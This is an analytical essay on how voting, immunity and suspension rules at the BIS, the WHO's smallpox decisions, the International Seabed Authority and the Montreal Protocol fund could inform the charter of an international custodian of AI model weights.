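Legal immunity is the best documented. Under the Charter, the bank's assets and all deposits are immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, seizure, confiscation, bans or limits on moving gold or currency across borders, and similar measures. Switzerland cannot withdraw this immunity alone, because it promised the other signatories not to amend the Charter without their agreement, and the Statutes prevail over any conflicting Swiss law. In 1936, sixteen governments signed a protocol in Brussels on the bank's immunities in other countries, and many more have joined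 since. According to the BIS, the protocol also covers assets that the bank has placed with third parties.

A custodian of AI weights could borrow much of this wording. The clause on moving gold and currency is close to what the custodian would need against export controls like the American order of June 2026. It would also need the rule on third parties if it rented space in somebody else's data centre. But an immunity binds only the governments that accept it, so Switzerland's promise would do little to protect a copy of an American model unless the United States had made a similar one.

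Contracts may matter just as much to the customers, but this is an inference. According to its published duties, the board sets the bank's strategy, supervises its management and carries out tasks listed in the Statutes, while the general manager runs the bank. These duties do not include approving individual withdrawals, which would make little sense for accounts that are repayable on demand. A customer who withdraws money seems to be collecting a debt, which doesn't require the directors' permission. If so, an African central bank has little reason to worry about who the directors are. But following customers' instructions without judging them can also be dangerous. In March 1939 the BIS transferred Czechoslovak gold to Germany's Reichsbank on instructions that the Czechoslovak central bank had given under German occupation.

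Customers can also go elsewhere. A central bank can store gold at home, in London or in New York, and it can buy government bonds directly. Deposits can move quickly. In the year to March 2026, the Americas' share of the bank's currency deposits rose from 9% to 21%, which works out to a rise from about SDR 32 billion to SDR 80 billion, while deposits from all other customers together fell by nearly SDR 20 billion. Nothing suggests those customers left in protest, but a board that treated depositors unfairly could expect to lose them.

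That would hurt the bank, because it depends on its customers. It made a net profit of SDR 1,018 million in 2025/26, and the margin on deposits was an important part of its income. Reputation therefore probably restrains the board as well, though this too is an inference. The bank's own statement that members trust its services is weak evidence, since any bank would put that in an annual report.

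Most of this protection would be lost in a custodian of AI weights, because producers would deposit the weights and other states, the beneficiaries, would ask to use them. At the BIS, the central bank that deposits gold is the one that later wants it. A promise that depositors can always have their property back would protect the producers, who would still have the original weights anyway. Producers could also take their deposits to a rival custodian, but beneficiaries would have none to take. The staff would therefore worry more about offending the supplier of the next model than about disappointing a state that pays little or nothing.

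The contract is the most useful part of the BIS arrangement for beneficiaries to copy. A charter could require the custodian to provide access, for example the use of a named model through the custodian's computers for five years, on conditions fixed at the start. The board would vote on the standard contract but not on individual requests, as the IAEA's Board does with the fuel bank. Most BIS customers have no board seats, but without such a contract, beneficiaries would need them.

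### A member without access

These protections did not stop the BIS from suspending Russia's central bank in 2022. On 10 March, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a BIS spokesperson announced that the Russian central bank had lost access to all BIS services, meetings and other activities, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The BIS's own notice dates the suspension from the end of February.

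Explaining the suspension, a BIS spokeswoman told the news agency AFP that the bank was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone get round them, according to RTÉ's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Russian central bank*. She did not say who had made the decision or cite any article of the Statutes. The sanctions came from the United States, European countries and their partners. The UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, had imposed none.

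Before the suspension, economists were unsure whether the sanctions covered accounts at the BIS, according to a press report carried in Regtech Africa's *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements*. The words "as applicable" leave open whether the BIS was legally required to act or chose to. The National Bank of Ukraine welcomed the decision in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services* and noted that it had appealed for such a step. It had no vote because it is not one of the 63 members.

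It is unclear whether the board ever voted. If it did, the result can hardly have been in doubt. On the 2026 board, 13 of the 18 directors, including all six permanent ones, come from places that imposed sanctions on Russia. The other five come from Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

The Charter's immunity did not prevent any of this, because it protects deposits from governments that try to seize them or restrict their movement, and here the bank itself stopped serving a customer. The bank had little choice. According to the BIS's *Financial statements*, about half of its assets are cash, kept mostly at central banks, and government securities, including treasury bills. Much of its business is in dollars and euros, and defying the governments behind those currencies would have put everyone else's deposits at risk. A custodian that bought its chips, electricity and network connections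 from the producers would face the same kind of pressure, even if its charter granted it immunity.

The suspension does not seem to have driven away other customers. Currency deposits reached a record SDR 399 billion at the end of 2025, almost four years into it. Perhaps most central banks saw the invasion as an extreme case that would never apply to them, or perhaps they had nowhere better to deposit their money. Many governments would want a custodian of AI weights to be able to suspend a state that had invaded its neighbour.

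The suspension procedure should worry a beneficiary state. Russia is still listed among the members with voting rights, with a footnote saying that its access is suspended. It lost its banking services and its place at meetings in one step, so it could not argue its case to other members there. A custodian could remove access and votes in separate steps, as the IMF does, list the grounds for suspension in advance and require a recorded vote, so that a suspended state would know who had decided and why. The BIS notice also has no end date. If each suspension lapsed after 90 days unless the board voted to renew it, the states that wanted to keep a member out would have to win another vote each time.

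## The World Health Assembly and the smallpox stocks: equal votes without possession

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, have equal votes on what should happen to the last stocks of the smallpox virus, but for about forty years only the American and Russian governments have held them. Most customers of the Bank for International Settlements, by contrast, have no vote there but can collect their own gold. A custodian of AI weights could end up like the WHO if it gave every state one vote but the copies stayed in the producers' data centres.

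### One state, one vote

The World Health Assembly, WHO's highest body, meets every year. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. Treaties, agreements with other international bodies and amendments to WHO's Constitution need two-thirds. The Constitution also lets a simple majority admit states that are not UN members. Producers might object to that rule in a custodian, since the beneficiaries could use it to enlarge their own majority.

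The usual argument for equal votes is sovereign equality, which M'Bow defended at UNESCO by comparing states with citizens. KEI (2024), an American research group, compared treaties and found equal votes in the League of Nations and the United Nations as well. Equal votes also require no measurement, so members avoid the disputes over formulas that have occurred at the IAEA and the IMF.

Beneficiary states would probably care more about how many votes each side has. In the imaginary custodian with four producers and 36 other members, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes, so the beneficiaries could pass any motion without a producer's vote. In 1998, when the smallpox dispute was reaching a critical point, the United States and Russia together had two of WHO's 191 votes.

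### The dates that passed

The Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), all known stocks of the virus, including collections that other countries had contributed, were in two laboratories by the mid-1980s. One stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is now at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Siberia. Both institutions are WHO collaborating centres, but they belong to their governments. In 1999 an expert committee recommended that WHO tell the contributing countries about any plan to destroy their strains, but this would not have given those countries a say in the decision.

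WHO's advisers had wanted the virus destroyed since 1986. The expert committee set the first two deadlines for destruction, and the Assembly itself set one in 1996.

| Year | Date for destruction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31 December 1993 | Scientists raised objections and the laboratories kept the virus |
| 1994 | 30 June 1995 | The Executive Board, which prepares the Assembly's work, postponed the question |
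| 1996 | 30 June 1999, after a further decision | In 1999 the Assembly allowed retention until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | None | The Assembly dropped the time limit |
| 2007 | None | The Assembly ordered a major review of the research |
| 2011 | None | The Assembly put the question off until 2014 |
| 2016 | None | The Assembly asked which research still needed live virus |
| 2024 | None | The Assembly endorsed retention, with a review by 2029 |

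In 1999 supporters of destroying the smallpox virus looked likely to win a vote. Of the 79 states that had answered a WHO survey the year before, 74 wanted to destroy the virus, four were undecided and one was opposed, so at most one of the two governments that held the virus can have opposed destruction. But 112 states had not replied, and the 74 were only 39% of the membership. The expert committee was less united, with five members for destruction by June, two for destruction after a review in five years and two for keeping the virus. WHO's staff had drafted a resolution that would have begun the destruction by 30 June.

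The Assembly compromised instead. It noted the lack of consensus and repeated its recommendation to destroy the virus, but let the two laboratories keep it for up to three more years, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999). CBS News later attributed the delay to American and Russian resistance. Even if the Assembly had passed the resolution to destroy the virus, only those two governments could have carried it out.

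The 1999 decision at least had an end date, so the permission would lapse unless members renewed it. Members dropped the end date in 2002. When the Executive Board discussed the deadline that January, Japan, which had earlier led the push for destruction, supported the American position, and only China objected. According to CBS News, China could not block the consensus because it had no seat on the Board at the time. In May the Assembly followed the Board's advice. Its resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), put off any new date until research results "allow consensus to be reached".

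That phrase in effect changed the voting rule for this one question. Under the Constitution, a majority could have set a date, and a later majority could still have overruled the resolution. But once members had agreed to wait for consensus, either of the two holders could prevent a date by disagreeing, and the virus stayed where it was in the meantime.

In 2006 Namibia, speaking for the African states, proposed 30 June 2010 as the new date for destroying the stocks. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, reported that South Africa, Cameroon and Iran supported the proposal. The working group did not reach agreement, although its Thai chair said that members had met "in front of the elevator, even in the restroom", according to CIDRAP, an American centre for research on infectious disease.

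In 2011, the United States asked to keep the smallpox stocks for another five years. *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011) reported that members refused. After two days of heated debate, they agreed by consensus to review the matter again in three years, according to Fox News' *UN puts off destroying last smallpox viruses*. Opponents of retention had therefore shortened the extension by two years.

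### Research by permission

The Assembly had more success in controlling what the laboratories did with the virus. Since 1999 the laboratories have been allowed to work on live virus only with WHO's agreement and under its control. An advisory committee with members from every WHO region reviews the projects, and WHO's staff approved ten in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). WHO-led international teams inspect both sites every two years, and WHO publishes their reports. WHO's rules also forbid any other laboratory from holding more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material.

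The ten approvals are weak evidence, since all ten projects may have been sound. A better test came in 2005, when the United States planned to genetically engineer the virus. The advisory committee approved such experiments, but governments reacted with "grave concern", according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing from the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists. WHO's Director-General then reversed the approval. *WHA agrees on “major review” of smallpox virus research* (Lim, 2007) reported that the Assembly banned all genetic engineering of the virus in 2007.

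An assembly with equal votes could restrict how one holder used the virus, but it could not take the virus away. The United States probably found a ban easier to accept than destruction because a ban only required it to refrain from something, while destruction was permanent. A producer of AI might similarly accept limits on how a custodian used a copy on its territory long before it let the board send that copy abroad.

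Inspectors can check only the stocks they know about. In June 2014, thirty years after governments had supposedly gathered all smallpox stocks in two places, an American facility turned out to have 16 old vials labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, and one of the strains was previously unknown. WHO staff watched as the vials were destroyed.

### Perhaps the members were persuaded

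Many members may have come to accept the scientific case for keeping the virus, so possession is not the only possible explanation for the repeated delays. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reports that in 2011, 27 countries backed the American position and only seven backed Iran, which led the campaign for destruction. But most of the 193 members were in neither group, and CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* describes several countries, mainly developing ones, pressing for immediate destruction.

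The change among African states is stronger evidence. In January 2024, the Comoros, speaking for WHO's African members at the Executive Board, welcomed the advisory committee's recommendation to continue research on antiviral drugs, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024). By then mpox, a related disease, had spread widely. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) counts almost 125,000 confirmed cases in 128 countries from 2022 to 2024 and notes that members credited smallpox research with helping against mpox.

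But the scientific need for live virus was narrower than arguments for retention sometimes suggested. Iran argued in 2011 that scientists could develop vaccines and drugs without it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks*. In 2018 most of the advisory committee agreed that vaccine development did not need live virus, except in studies already approved. The committee was divided over diagnostic tests, and a majority still saw a need for live virus only in developing antiviral drugs.

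The holders of the smallpox stocks had only to wait, and delay also strengthened their case for keeping them. By 2016 laboratories could in principle make the virus from published genetic data, so destroying the stocks would no longer remove it for good. Delay would help AI producers too, since old weights lose value.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the second seems stronger for 2024 than for 1999. They are hard to separate because states that expected the holders to keep the virus anyway had little reason to insist on a vote. A custodian's board might likewise always reach consensus because its members saw little point in insisting on a vote, rather than because they agreed.

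In 2024 Thailand still wanted the virus destroyed. Its delegate told the Board that until it was, developing countries should get new vaccines and drugs at low cost, and the states that wanted to keep the virus should pay. In a brief for that year's Assembly, the People's Health Movement doubted that countries would share vaccines fairly in an outbreak. WHO's emergency reserve gives some reason for this doubt, because about nine-tenths of it was only pledged in 2019. WHO held 2.8 million doses in Switzerland, and France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States had pledged another 27 million from their own stores. Beneficiaries of AI should likewise distinguish weights that a custodian holds from weights that a producer has promised to supply.

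The Board noted the report without a vote. That May the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, and it plans to return to the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. In 2026 the stocks are still in Atlanta and Siberia.

### The price of a vote

Equal voting also gives every state a vote it can sell. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) looks for evidence of this in yearly data on the aid each country received. It estimates that when a country took a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, its aid from the United States rose by an average of 59% and its aid from the United Nations by 8%.

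The timing suggests that the seat caused the increase, because aid rose when a country joined the Council and fell when it left. The effect was also larger in years with important diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more. The researchers measured importance by counting New York Times stories about the Council, according to Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006). Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* reports that aid rose by 166% in very active years. Most of the extra UN aid seems to have come through the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States has a lot of influence.

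The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Kuziemko and Werker (2004) estimated that American aid rose by 77% and UN aid by 42% in a typical important year.

Game Theory 101's *Bribery on the Security Council* lists three other possible reasons for the pattern. The United States may be buying general goodwill instead of particular votes, membership may draw attention to a country's needs, or states that are active abroad may be more likely both to win seats and to attract aid. The sudden drop in aid when a term ends counts against the last two, since a country does not suddenly become obscure or inactive. Goodwill fits the timing, but a state that needed other members' votes for its access to AI would hardly care whether a producer had bought those votes or the voters' goodwill.

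Later research supports the main finding. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that temporary Council members also got softer terms from the IMF. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses records of how Council members voted between 1960 and 2015, and finds that the United States bought votes with both its own aid and IMF loans. It argues that a government rewards its friends openly and uses an international organisation to reward states its public distrusts.

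One vote of 15 in the Security Council is worth more than one of 190 in the World Health Assembly, so these results probably overstate the problem for a large assembly. A higher voting threshold makes it cheaper to buy enough votes to block a release. In the 40-member custodian, the four producers would need 16 more votes to stop a release that requires a simple majority, but only ten to stop one that requires two-thirds.

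A secret ballot would discourage vote buying, because buyers would find it harder to check how members had voted. It would also keep a suspended state from learning who had voted against it. A custodian could use secret ballots for releases and recorded votes for suspensions, though producers would probably want to know who had voted to release their models.

### Leaving with the virus

A powerful state that dislikes an organisation can also leave it. WHO's Constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but when Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current fiscal year. President Trump ordered withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

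The US withdrawal harmed WHO severely, according to 林 (2026) in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. WHO cut its core budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, as other countries also reduced their contributions. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost a quarter of them within about six months.

China has not filled the funding gap that the United States left when it quit the WHO. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China is now the largest payer of compulsory dues, but that its voluntary donations were still low in 2025. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that there was no record of any payment 17 months later.

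The United States still uses its money to influence global health from outside WHO. In July 2026 it released $600 million for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, while cutting WHO off from the alliance's funding (Dominican Republic Post, *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding*, 2026). It has also proposed to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization (Samantaroy, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*, September 2026).

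None of this shows that equal votes drive powerful states away. The United States largely got the outcome it wanted on smallpox, and a senior American health official justified the withdrawal by citing WHO's failure to act on early warnings about Covid-19. But equal votes gave the other members no way to keep the United States in or replace its money. The Assembly can suspend the vote and services of a member that doesn't pay, but that doesn't deter a state that is already leaving. An AI producer would need a custodian's services less than any other member, so the same penalty would have little effect on it.

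The United States left WHO but kept its stock of smallpox virus. WHO inspected the facility in Atlanta in May 2024, so on the usual two-year cycle the next inspection was due in 2026, after the withdrawal. A custodian's charter could require deposited weights to stay with the custodian when a producer leaves. That clause would protect only the copies stored outside the producer's territory, unless members divided control of the weights among themselves.

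## The International Seabed Authority: interest groups that can each block a decision

At the World Health Assembly, a majority could outvote the two states that held the smallpox virus but could not make them destroy it. The International Seabed Authority also gives its members equal votes, but it protects minorities on its 36-member Council. It sorts most Council members into four chambers by interest, and a majority in any one chamber can block most decisions. Three states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 support.

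The Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares these minerals the common heritage of mankind. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), this means that no state may claim them, mining must benefit humankind as a whole, and members must share the proceeds fairly. There are no proceeds yet, because nobody has mined the deep sea commercially. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

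### What the industrial countries refused

When governments negotiated the convention, a few industrial countries had companies that might one day mine the deep seabed, and most countries had none. Equal votes suited the majority, which could then set the terms for a resource that belonged to everyone. The industrial countries would supply the money and take the risks, so they did not want to be outvoted on how much they could mine or what they had to pay.

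The original rules, in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, already gave them some protection. The most sensitive decisions, including the adoption of mining rules, needed consensus, meaning that no Council member formally objected. But the convention itself imposed several burdens that no Council vote could remove. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, almost all developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994).

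After four years of consultations, governments revised the terms in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which overrides the convention where the two conflict.

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council votes on substance | Two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, unless a majority in any chamber is opposed |
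| Mining rules and revenue sharing | Consensus | Consensus |
| Assembly of all members | Supreme organ, sets general policy | Sets policy together with the Council and needs its recommendation on money |
| The Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company | Members must finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Mining technology | Contractors must share it | Developing states seek it on commercial terms |
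| Output | The Authority limits it | No limits beyond trade rules and commercial principles |
| Reserved consumer's seat | The largest consumer of the minerals | The largest economy when the convention took effect |

The UN General Assembly wanted the revision to bring universal participation, and it largely did. The Authority now has 172 member states, plus the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, including nearly all the industrial countries. The effect of the chambers is hard to separate from that of other changes, because the same agreement removed the duties to pay for a mine and share technology. A government that joined after 1994 may have cared more about the money than about the votes.

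To gain wider membership, developing countries gave up the parts of the bargain that would have given them the means to mine. The Enterprise, which was supposed to mine on behalf of everyone, still has only an interim head and does not operate a mine. Beneficiary states negotiating over a custodian of AI weights could face the same trade, with producers agreeing to join only if the promise of access is replaced by a promise to sell it at market prices.

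The agreement also took effect quickly. The General Assembly adopted it in July 1994, and from November the states that had consented to its adoption applied it provisionally unless they gave notice otherwise. States that had already ratified the convention could sign under a simplified procedure that bound them after a year if they raised no objection. The agreement came fully into force in July 1996, once 40 states had accepted it, including at least seven from a list of early investors in seabed mining. The IAEA's 1999 amendment has still not taken effect, partly because a state's failure to respond has the same effect as a refusal.

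### Thirty-six seats and a vacancy for Washington

The Assembly elects the Council in five groups. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. The exporters have seats because seabed mining could seriously harm their economies. Six more seats go to developing states with special interests, such as island states, landlocked countries and states with large populations. The Assembly fills the other 18 seats by region.

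For voting, the consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber. The developing states in the special-interest and regional seats together form a fourth. Industrial states in regional seats belong to no chamber, so their votes count only towards the two-thirds majority.

The criteria are more precise than the IAEA's "most advanced"; a consumer must account for more than 2% of world consumption or net imports. Before each election the Assembly lists the states that qualify for the consumer, investor, exporter and special-interest groups, and a state that qualifies for several may represent only one. Each of these groups nominates exactly as many candidates as it has seats, so the Assembly has no real choice between them. In July 2026 it elected 18 members by acclamation, with a series of agreements to pass seats between states. France and Germany, for example, will each give up an investor's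 seat to the Netherlands for a year. Such swaps let more states serve, but only with their group's support.

One consumer's seat is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state wants it. That state is the United States, though the clause doesn't name it, and this won't change if China's economy becomes larger. The United States was a provisional member until November 1998 but has never been a full member. Members still keep a place available for it. Italy won a consumer's seat in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States became a member.

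Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That explanation is doubtful, because the US government signed the 1994 agreement but the Senate never approved it. A reserved seat takes little away from the other members, and a custodian could keep one for a producer that stayed outside, but it is a weak inducement to join. The American seat would carry one vote, and the United States would need two allies among the four consumers to block anything.

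### Three votes against thirty-three

Suppose that 22 of the 36 Council members are developing states in the fourth chamber, two are industrial states in regional seats, and all 36 members vote. An ordinary motion of substance then needs 24 votes to pass, so 13 votes against would defeat it even if no chamber blocked it.

Suppose 33 Council members vote for a motion and three vote against it. The motion passes if the three come from different chambers. If all three are investors, they form a majority of their chamber and the motion fails despite 92% support in the Council. Two investors could not block it, because a tie within a chamber does not count as opposition.

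| Chamber | Members | Votes that block an ordinary motion | Votes that save a recommended mining plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Investors | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Exporters | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Developing states | 22 | 12 | 11 |
| Whole Council, regardless of chamber | 36 | 13 | 13 |

Every chamber can block a decision, but this rule helps the small groups far more than the large one. Without it, blocking would take 13 votes. Developing states can block through their chamber with 12, one fewer. Investors need only three, and without the rule they could not block a decision alone because their chamber has fewer than 13 members.

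The last column of the table concerns a different rule, which applies when a company wants to explore or mine. Its plan first goes to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts that decides by simple majority. If the Commission recommends the plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. Two investors who vote for the plan can therefore save it even if the other 34 Council members want to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally passes after 60 days. (The 1982 rules were even kinder to applicants, because a rejection needed consensus among everyone except the states behind the application.)

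In a custodian of AI weights, the applicants would be beneficiary states. If its charter copied this rule for releases, a technical panel would assess each request, and access would be granted unless a large majority of the board voted against it within two months. This default would strongly favor beneficiaries. Producers would probably accept it, if at all, only for use through the custodian's own computers, and would then fight over who sat on the panel. The Authority's own panel, the Commission, has grown from a planned 15 members to 41.

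The exact wording of the chamber rule would matter even more in a custodian, because so few states would be in the producers' chamber. If only the United States and China qualified, and a motion failed when a majority of the chamber opposed it, both would have to object to block it, since one of two is not a majority. If a motion instead needed the approval of a majority of the chamber, either state could block it alone. A beneficiary state should insist on the first wording for releases and be ready for the producers to insist on the second.

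### Licences from another regulator

The United States has its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets a federal agency license American companies to mine in international waters. The government hardly used it for decades. On 24 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up these licences to make the country less dependent on foreign minerals.

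A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, had announced a month earlier that it would apply under American law. Two of its subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the company's American subsidiary applied for many of the same stretches of seabed.

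Other companies followed, including Deep Sea Minerals, which cleared an early check in June 2026 (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). In September, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application without showing the public the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

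The applications also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise. Contractors contribute these reserved areas when they get their own, and the areas are supposed to give developing countries a share of the seabed to mine. The system resembles a custodian that takes a deposit from each producer for the use of everyone else, except that the Authority's deposit lies on the ocean floor, where anyone with the right ship can reach it.

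### The Authority's reply

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that mining without the Authority would violate international law. That July the Council asked the Commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches. All replied that there was nothing to report, and two added that the question was unlawful.

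The two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious cases brought before the tribunal's seabed judges. On 18 July 2026 the judges let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to explain its procedure to the companies. The Council gave the Commission until its second session of 2027 to do so, about two years after the inquiry began.

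Two days after the ruling, the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's exploration contract for five years. The International Seabed Authority (2026) dates the contract to 22 July 2011, and such contracts run for 15 years, so it was due to expire two days after the Council's decision. The Council had limited room to refuse. The 1994 agreement requires it to approve an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but, for reasons beyond its control, could not get ready to mine, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission had recommended approval, and many Council members stressed that the extension would not prejudge the inquiry.

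Greenpeace questioned the company's good faith, pointing out that the American application used data gathered under the Authority's contracts. For now the company can keep its exclusive rights from one regulator while asking another for permission to mine. A custodian's charter could prevent this by making participation conditional on not seeking the same thing elsewhere, and by naming the body that decides whether a participant has broken that condition.

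The Assembly also discussed asking the tribunal for an opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the convention. It could have voted on the request, and a two-thirds majority would have been enough. Members agreed that the matter was serious but not on what to ask or how to ask it, and they postponed the matter until 2027.

### Twelve years of draft rules

The Authority cannot offer companies a better licence because it has not finished its rules for commercial mining, which it has worked on since 2014. The Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations in July 2025, according to *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025). A year later, members still disagreed about how to share the income, which kinds of deposit the rules should cover, and whether detailed standards had to be ready at the same time as the regulations.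 Talks resume in March 2027.

The 1994 agreement has a remedy for such delays. A state whose company wants to mine can ask the Council for the rules, which it must complete within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider any pending application and can approve it provisionally under the general principles of the treaties. Nauru made this request in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline. The clause puts pressure on members to agree but doesn't force them to, and The Metals Company turned to the US government instead of testing the clause.

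### Reassurance or deadlock?

The argument for chambers is that each side can join without fear of being outvoted on what matters most to it. The Authority's membership supports this, though the revision also removed large costs, which may also explain why states joined. The Council has approved dozens of exploration contracts, so the rules did not prevent all business.

The Authority's unfinished mining rules are poor evidence that chambers with blocking power leave a body unable to act. The rules need consensus, so any one of the Council's 36 members can stop them, and a Council without chambers would be just as stuck. Exploration plans, by contrast, go through when members fail to agree. The default outcome when members disagree seems to explain more of the Authority's record than the chambers do.

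Some members are also content to leave the mining rules unfinished. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, mainly because scientists know so little about the life it would destroy. If a custodian gave no access to model weights until its board agreed on rules, producers could benefit from delay in the same way, without ever having to vote against a release.

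The dispute over a pause also divides states within the same chamber. Mexico supports a moratorium, while Tonga sponsors one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, and the Assembly elected both to regional seats in July 2026. Both will sit in the chamber of developing states, which cannot block a decision for one without disappointing the other. In a custodian, a beneficiary state that feared cyberattacks might likewise want the opposite of one that urgently needed the models for its hospitals. A charter could let members regroup every few years, though whoever ran the regrouping would gain a good deal of power.

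### Staying out

The United States left the WHO and never became a full member of the Authority, so no arrangement of chambers could have bound it. It attends the Authority's meetings as an observer, and in July 2026 it defended its own licensing procedure there. A veteran delegate, asked whether mining might begin before members had agreed on rules, told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that this "can no longer be ruled out".

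A state that stays out of the convention may still be bound by some of its duties. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage beforehand bind the United States as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Mathlouthi separates these duties from the convention's bargain over who gets the minerals. If AI law developed in the same way, a producer outside the custodian might have to prevent its models from harming other countries but would not have to give beneficiary states the access they joined for.

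An AI producer could stay out even more easily than a mining state, since it already has the weights and needs nobody's permission to run them. Members could probably best attract producers by making their approval valuable. The Metals Company applied to extend its contract with the Authority while it pursued an American permit, perhaps because other countries would recognise its rights under that contract. A company that sells AI abroad might value the custodian's recognition for similar reasons, if members made it a condition for selling to their governments.

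## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund: equal blocs of donors and recipients

The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority and lost little as a result. Staying out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, was riskier, because its members had agreed to ban trade with outsiders in the chemicals it controls. India and China stayed out anyway. In 1990, to encourage more countries to join, the members created a fund that pays developing countries' costs of giving up those chemicals, and gave the recipients half the seats on the committee that runs it. A custodian of AI weights would depend on a similar bargain.

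The main chemicals were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Replacing them was expensive. A common CFC refrigerant cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while a substitute was expected to cost $3 (Talbot, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*). The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of switching, such as converting a factory, paying patent royalties or retraining staff. Developing countries qualify if they use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year.

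### Seven seats each

The Fund's Executive Committee has 14 members, seven from qualifying developing countries and seven from the other parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. Each group picks its own members, and the yearly meeting of all parties endorses them. The chair alternates between the groups every year, and the vice-chair comes from the other group. In 2025 the chair was from Italy and the vice-chair from Lesotho, according to the Multilateral Fund.

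The members look for consensus first. If that fails, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those voting in each group. When all 14 vote, it needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any five members can block it, and so can any four from the same group.

| Donors in favour | Recipients in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 9 | Fails, one vote short |
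| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, no majority of recipients |
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, despite a majority on each side |

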